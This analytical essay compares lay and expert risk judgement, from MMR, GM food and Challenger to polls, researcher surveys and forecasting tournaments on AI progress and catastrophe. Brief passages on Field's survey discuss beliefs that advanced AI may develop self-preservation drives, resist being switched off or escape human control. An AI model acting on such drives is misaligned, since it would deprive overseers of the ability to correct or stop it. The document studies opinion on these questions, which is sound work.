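The parents' observation was honest, but coincidence could easily explain it. Children have their first MMR injection soon after their first birthday, around the age when many parents of autistic children begin to notice signs. Suppose that 600,000 children have the injection each year, that 1 in 100 is autistic, and that the parents of those 6,000 first notice signs at a random point in a two-year period around the injection. Then 250 families will first notice signs in the month after the injection, even if the vaccine does not cause autism, and each will have a vivid story. Parents cannot detect the coincidence by watching one child, because that requires a comparison with unvaccinated children. Danish researchers made that comparison in 2002 with more than half a million children and found autism no more common among the vaccinated.

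Laypeople were not the only ones at fault. Wakefield was a doctor writing in a respected journal, so relying on credentials would also have misled people. The journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had been paying Wakefield, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper only in 2010. British newspapers and broadcasters, meanwhile, presented the two sides as evenly matched. *Towards a Better Map* (2003), by Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers, reported that about half the public thought the evidence was equally balanced, and fewer than a quarter knew that most of it favoured the vaccine. Some people still held the belief after the large studies, and by then they were overlooking the evidence against it.

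Strong conviction is a poor sign that a layperson has studied the subject. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked more than 2,000 American and European adults for their views on genetically modified food and how well they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics (CU Boulder, *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds*, 2019). The more strongly people opposed genetically modified food, the less they knew and the more they thought they understood. Among the most extreme opponents, those who rated their own understanding highest tended to score lowest. According to the abstract published by CU Boulder, the researchers found much the same for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

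So the pattern holds on some subjects but not others. A low score on a genetics quiz doesn't make someone wrong about a policy. People also oppose modified crops because they dislike the companies that sell them, and knowing genetics has no bearing on that objection. The finding matters for anyone who wants to consult laypeople, because an open meeting will attract people with strong opinions, and on some subjects those people overrate their knowledge the most. Sullivan avoided this problem in Cambridge by picking the members himself and making them listen for 75 hours.

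### What people mean by "risky"

Laypeople and experts sometimes disagree about things other than facts. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, as did a group of students. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, well below swimming. The professionals ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd.

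The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Mistaken ideas about those numbers don't seem to explain why the others ranked the hazards differently. When Slovic's team asked, League members guessed that nuclear power would kill about 20 people in an average year, fewer than anything else on the list, but that it might kill about a hundred times as many in a disastrous year.

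To find out what else affected the ratings, Slovic had people score each hazard on scales such as how new it was, whether people could control it and how many it might kill at once. Statistical analysis showed that most of the scales fell into two groups, with the scales in each group tending to rise and fall together. Slovic called one group "dread", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and the other "unknown", which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to take effect. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that laypeople's ratings of risk were closely related to dread, while the experts' were not.

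A technology that kills 100 people every year and one that kills nobody for 99 years and then 10,000 people at once both average 100 deaths a year. Someone who thinks losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people scattered across a country will call the second technology riskier, without making an arithmetic mistake. But if dread leads people to believe that the disaster will come every ten years instead of every hundred, they are wrong about a fact and should be told so.

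It was still uncertain whether experts judged the facts more accurately than laypeople. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and later ones compared groups that also differed in ways known to affect ratings of risk. Women, for example, tend to rate many hazards as riskier than men do, so a difference between mostly male engineers and mostly female volunteers may reflect gender rather than expertise.

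Researchers had rarely tested whether experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople, so the lack of evidence for an expert advantage did not mean there was none. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe knew of only one earlier study that had compared both groups' estimates with the actual figures. In that study, 15 experts came closer than laypeople to the real annual numbers of deaths. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters, whose job is to price such risks, with university students. The underwriters did better on several measures, but not by much. Both studies concern familiar dangers with published statistics, and someone who is mediocre at estimating national death rates may still be very good at judging whether a particular bridge will stand.

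### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's engineers and managers differed by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk of failure. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching, but their managers overruled them.

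The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Anyone could have done that calculation, and the result should have been enough to make people ask where the managers' figure came from.

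The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about 1 flight in 68. If p is the chance of loss on each flight, and it stays the same throughout, the chance of losing at least two is:

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴

NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was roughly one in a million. The engineers were much closer, though they may also have been too optimistic, since NASA later calculated that the risk on the early flights had been about 1 in 10.

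Feynman also showed how managers had justified their confidence to themselves. On earlier flights hot gas had burned into the seals, in one case a third of the way through, and the managers described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all. If a lorry crosses a bridge and a beam cracks a third of the way through, that does not show the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

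In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who produce a technical result know how uncertain it is, because they remember every assumption they made. The most certain people are those who are committed to the programme and rely on the result without producing it, such as NASA's managers. Outsiders who distrust the programme, or back a rival one, are uncertain again. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

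The trough is a useful pattern to look for, but it has exceptions. Myanna Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, found that some climate modellers trusted their own models too much, and that scientists who worked mainly with weather observations could be more critical. Arthur Samuel is another exception, because he built the checkers program and was sure that such machines were harmless. If the pattern holds in AI, the most overconfident people will be executives, sales staff and customers rather than the researchers who train the models, and a company's official spokesperson will be a poor source on what the company knows about risk.

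### How far the cases carry over to AI

Some laypeople have local knowledge of AI's everyday harms, much as the Cumbrian farmers had of their sheep. The clinicians who noticed a father's illness in his daughter's chart knew something the engineers did not, and a developer who ignores such people will make mistakes like fencing in the sheep. But nobody has local knowledge of a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without trouble is more like the parent with one vaccinated child, who knows a single case well but has nothing to compare it with.

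We know the parents were wrong about MMR because later studies settled the question. Researchers could write a quiz on how neural networks work, and the most fervent believers and disbelievers in AI catastrophe might do badly on it, but no one could grade their estimates of how likely the catastrophe is. Slovic's work suggests that people will probably rate the risk of an AI escaping human control as high whatever its true probability, because such an AI would be new, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone. Their alarm is therefore weak evidence of the probability, though it is better evidence of how much they would give up to avoid the risk.

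The bentonite trial failed while the scientists were watching, and the Shuttle's losses eventually showed whose estimate was better. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, but comparing how many break-ins, leaks or wrong medical notes an AI company's managers predict with how many occur could show whether those managers are in a certainty trough.

Cambridge is the closest match, because its experts disagreed and there had been no accident to learn from. But its board had an easier job, because it had to judge only one kind of laboratory in one city, and the council could enforce the board's decision. The bacteria also stayed much the same while the board deliberated, whereas a company might replace an AI model before a panel finished a six-month review. The procedure can carry over: a narrow question, the right to demand documents, witnesses from both sides and plenty of time,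 which organisers of citizens' panels on AI have also tried to provide. However, a panel that copied Cambridge too closely would spend nearly all its time on accidents and very little on deliberate misuse.

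## Surveys of the public, AI developers and AI researchers

Slovic's work on dread suggests that people will fear an AI that nobody can control, and polls show that most Americans do. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published the following month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

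When YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults in October 2025, 53% thought the destruction of humanity by AI was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic cannot be the main reason for this fear, because he resigned the following September. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so most of the fear does not come from disliking the product.

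### Where experts and the public differ

The Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to the US public and to "AI experts" (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences dealt with policy, business or ethics, so a lawyer who has never programmed could count as an expert.

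| Share who said this in 2024 | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
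| Highly concerned about people losing touch with each other | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts expected much more good from AI than the public did, but they were just as worried about false information and bias. Both groups also worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. The public's mood has changed little since then. In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*).

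Part of the gap in optimism between the experts and the public arises because most of the experts were men, not because of their expertise. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, which would narrow the 39-point gap by only six or seven points.

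Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know about safeguards that academics don't see, or may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. People who distrust these companies may also avoid working for them.

University College London ran a larger survey that summer, emailing 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from 92 countries. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Of the researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*,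 2025). In a 2023 British government survey, 28% of the public saw more risks. But when the researchers and the British public picked harms from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

Some people who are optimistic about AI also take its dangers seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public. A larger share of the public saw risks without great benefits.

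Practitioners were far gloomier in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) than in the other surveys. The paper reports a 2025 survey of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. AI's current effect on society was negative according to 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners. Only 33% of the practitioners were favourable about the long term, against 56% of Pew's experts. The sample may explain much of this difference, because Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most were European. The practitioners were still more hopeful than the public, as in the other surveys, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

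About 30% of the public respondents, or some 64 people, worked in technology but not in AI, and Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between them and the rest of the public. If programming made people more relaxed about AI, these respondents should have answered more like the practitioners. However, not everyone who works in technology can program, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

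### Three ways of asking about extinction

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers about catastrophe, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with the audience of an event at Harvard.

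The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Grace's team also worded the question in other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

These researchers and the American public are easy to compare badly. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, so the poll's 73% does not show that the public thinks extinction more likely than researchers do. YouGov's question is more informative, because it asked about likelihood. If "somewhat likely" means at least a 50% chance, then 53% of Americans gave at least that. The largest share of researchers who could have done so is:

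16.2 / 50 = 32.4%

A larger share would have pushed the mean above 16.2% even if everyone else had answered zero. On this reading, the public really thinks catastrophe is more likely than researchers did in 2023, though some people may say "somewhat likely" when they mean a one-in-five chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues got a very different impression when they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a team member, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction.

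The 3.4% figure for existential risk suggests that researchers think about much else besides extinction. It doesn't mean they consider extinction unlikely, because a person can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction (the median estimate) and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, about as many as named malicious use, though the true total is probably lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

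O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future by asking them for a probability, and that the organisation that ran it focuses on existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell ignored the invitation to take part, and suspects that people who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard are more likely to reply. That criticism applies at least as strongly to the UCL survey, which had a response rate of 7.6%. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

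Both surveys are also old for this field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In UCL's 2024 survey, 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. The two questions are too different to measure a change of opinion, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown.

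### What researchers think of the public

More researchers told UCL that their greatest worry about AI was the public misunderstanding it (5.4%) than said their greatest worry was extinction. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, concludes that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. Modhvadia explained to Communications of the ACM that this means they assume people distrust AI because they know too little about it. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Company and university researchers did not differ significantly in the share who thought computer scientists were best placed to understand those risks.

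The researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", roughly meaning in discussions of how society uses AI rather than what researchers build. Only 0.1% of the written answers, about four people, named a lack of public involvement as the main worry. Still, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects.

Researchers disagree among themselves about some of what they call public misunderstanding, though the deficit model may be right about particular facts. One researcher complained that people fail to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Yet 51% of the researchers in the same survey thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable, so a layperson who takes AI's intelligence seriously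 agrees with many researchers.

Modhvadia draws on British research by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes to argue that people have nuanced views about AI without needing to know the technical details. The technology workers in Loakman and Lin's survey also fit the deficit model poorly, since they presumably know more about computers than most people but were no more favourable to AI. Loakman and Lin nevertheless conclude that the public needs to be better informed, and that practitioners should talk more to people outside the industry. Their survey did not test whether better information would bring the two groups closer.

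### Why some AI experts worry more than others

Researchers sometimes apply the deficit model to each other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many AI experts are unworried about catastrophe because they don't know the research on it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did the study. About 10% replied (111 responses), and 87 people reached the final third of the questions.

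The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

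The views of these clusters overlap. Of all the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views by thinking that the danger is real but smaller than generally claimed.

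Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. Another was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Field's abstract gives the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21%, but this is a mistake. The full results are:

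- 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it
- 16% knew a little about it
- 21% knew a fair amount about it or knew it well

At least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence. The true share is probably higher, because the other 63% includes people who recognised the term but knew nothing more about it. The finding is still striking, because the idea is basic to arguments about catastrophe.

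Experts who knew fewer of these terms were less concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But fewer than a quarter of respondents knew the term, so the 15% represents three or four people. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity was associated with only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

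Field's preferred explanation is that experts are sceptical because they have not met the arguments. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about it and so pick up the vocabulary. Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped to separate the two explanations. Each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because with about 22 people per text and less than five minutes' reading, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

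The way Field found the safety researchers is a more serious problem. Most came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which recruits people who want to work on AI safety, so they were bound to be both worried and familiar with the terms. Field's percentages match 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. A group of 8 sounds too small to matter, but it can produce a correlation by itself. If knowledge and concern are unrelated within each group, the correlation across everybody is:

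r = −p × (1 − p) × F × B / (s × t)

Here p is the share of safety researchers. F is how much more familiar they are with the term than everyone else, and B is how much less they believe that the risks are overstated. The standard deviations s and t measure how much people vary in familiarity and in belief. In Field's results, p is about 0.09, B is about 1.7 points and t is about 1.2. If F is 2.5 points and s is 1.3, which are invented but reasonable figures, then r is about −0.22, almost the same as the correlation Field found. Recalculating the correlation for the academics alone would show whether any of it remains.

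The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine learning, especially with harder topics such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. A sceptic could reverse Field's argument and claim that people fear AI because they don't understand the engineering. The evidence for that claim is about as good as the evidence for Field's, and the same objections apply. Vocabulary is also a crude measure of understanding. Among the academics, 44% had at most heard of Markov random fields, and many of them were presumably good at their jobs. About half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about the term for the argument behind it.

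Whatever causes the correlation, many of the people in Field's survey could build AI systems but had not studied the main arguments that such systems might be dangerous. An AI researcher who dismisses those arguments may have examined them closely or may never have read them, and their machine learning publications won't show which.

### Disagreement without error

Practitioners and the public also differ over values. Before ChatGPT was released, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). The practitioners rated values such as fairness and privacy as less important than the representative sample did, and they ranked their priorities differently. This disagreement does not establish that practitioners have a blind spot,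 because the survey did not test whether either group was wrong.

When experts and the public disagree about AI, both are sometimes right. Three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. AI researchers are in great demand and many other people fear for their jobs, so each group may have judged its own prospects correctly. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit consent. The two groups have different interests here, since practitioners need the data and the public includes the people who wrote it.

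Polls are most useful for finding out what risks people will accept, because the public's opinion is part of the answer to that question. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than that of commercial aviation. But people can demand perfect safety in a survey without giving anything up. Some might accept more risk if they heard what a safer system would cost or be unable to do.

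Other disagreements are about facts. The public was more worried about jobs in general, but 62% of Pew's experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. The gap may reflect the experts' greater knowledge of self-driving vehicles or the public's greater knowledge of what truck drivers do besides driving. Employment figures for 2044 will show which group was closer.

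## How well each group has forecast AI progress

Some predictions about AI can now be checked against what happened. These checks test whether the people who know AI best have been better than outsiders at judging how fast it would improve, though they can't settle who is right about catastrophe.

### Keeping score

Forecasting researchers often grade a prediction with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability a person stated (p) and the outcome (o), which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

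score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks rain has a 70% chance and says so can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

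A single score shows very little about a forecaster's skill, because bad forecasters are sometimes lucky. Separating skill from luck takes many questions that don't all depend on the same event.

### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Researchers first gave that name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency, as Reynolds explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitics, so they are outsiders to AI, but about the best-qualified outsiders available.

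The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The organisers hoped debate would bring the groups' views together, so they had participants argue in teams and offered money for accuracy. *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, reports that the two sides did not converge. Both had good reason to keep their views, since the experts knew more about the subject and the superforecasters had a record of being right about others.

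By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI. Three were results on the tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading questions about long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event and each group as one forecaster.

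| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU result | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but both groups forecast poorly. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, much better than either group's score.

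Four wins out of four is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because much the same advance in language models lay behind all four results, making them closer to one surprise than to four. The institute reported no significance test for the AI questions alone. Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference well within what chance could produce.

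Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. Experts in both AI and green technology expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and that faster change happened in AI but not in green technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm people have for their own field and been lucky that theirs advanced quickly.

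Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse than the experts or the superforecasters, at about the level of the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. This was by far the largest gap in the comparison, and it counts against the view that common sense is enough. But the typical expert and the typical superforecaster both failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend, so a layperson who extended the trend would have done at least as well as most of them.

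Extending trends has worked fairly well for AI over short periods too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one clear miss among the benchmark forecasts it checked, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The reasons forecasters gave suggest that some had not extended the existing trend, while others had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Knowing how to build a model would not have prevented the second mistake, which was about how companies behave.

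### The prize problems

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and compares its forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered the second survey, in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were staff at policy think tanks (LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025)). The economists and think tank staff made up more than half of the respondents, and many people in those groups have never built an AI system.

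One question in that survey was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and people had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 20.4% chance of doing so, the median superforecaster gave it 20.5%, and the public's forecasts were similar. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such "creative mathematical work at all".

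About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). By December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The three groups had all given nearly the same answer, so none was closer than the others.

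The quarter of experts who had given at least an even chance came closest. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. It took 20 months, and a rival company did it first. Low forecasters mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Suspicion of Hassabis's motives was reasonable, but it led them to discount what he knew as an insider and made their forecasts less accurate.

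The forecasts are hard to score because a question counts as settled here only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told Reynolds that finding this rule was "super satisfying". It let him put the chance of an accepted solution by 2027 at 2%, against the experts' 10%, while giving 40% for 2030. If the institute accepts a solution in 2029, Mayland will score 0.0004 and 0.36 on the two dates, and the median expert 0.01 and 0.63, where lower is better. Mayland's better score for 2027 would come entirely from reading the rules, and an expert who had expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 could easily have scored worse on that date.

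### The superforecasters change their minds

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, this result was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

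All three groups were therefore on course to underestimate AI progress, and their forecasts differed little. They disagreed more about the longer term. The median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Superforecasters had also changed their views more than the other groups since the previous summer. The institute asked people to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters had halved. Good forecasters are supposed to change their minds when they have been wrong, and the superforecasters seem to have done so here. This also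 makes their 2022 figures a poor guide to what they think now.

By early summer the superforecasters were, if anything, more worried than the experts about medium-sized disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

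The median member of this public sample gave a disaster far smaller than human extinction about a one-in-three chance. That is odd, because most Americans in YouGov's poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The samples differ, and people may have had different deadlines in mind, but the comparison still suggests that many people who tick "somewhat likely" don't mean an even chance. It also suggests that laypeople are not simply more alarmed than experts, since how alarmed they seem depends on how they are asked.

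The newest survey, from June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI advances rapidly and 85 if it advances slowly, but these forecasts can't be checked for decades.

### Virologists predict a test and an experiment

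Knowing a field well does not always help people predict what AI will do in it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test about laboratory experiments that go wrong. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025, before the forecasts were published (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). On questions in their own specialities, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

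Both the specialists and the generalists were mostly wrong here, by five years or more, and the institute's summary does not show that either group was closer. The mistake affected their estimates of risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI acquired several abilities, including matching the virologists (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). Some of the experts had expected a large part of the danger to arise in the next decade when it was already present.

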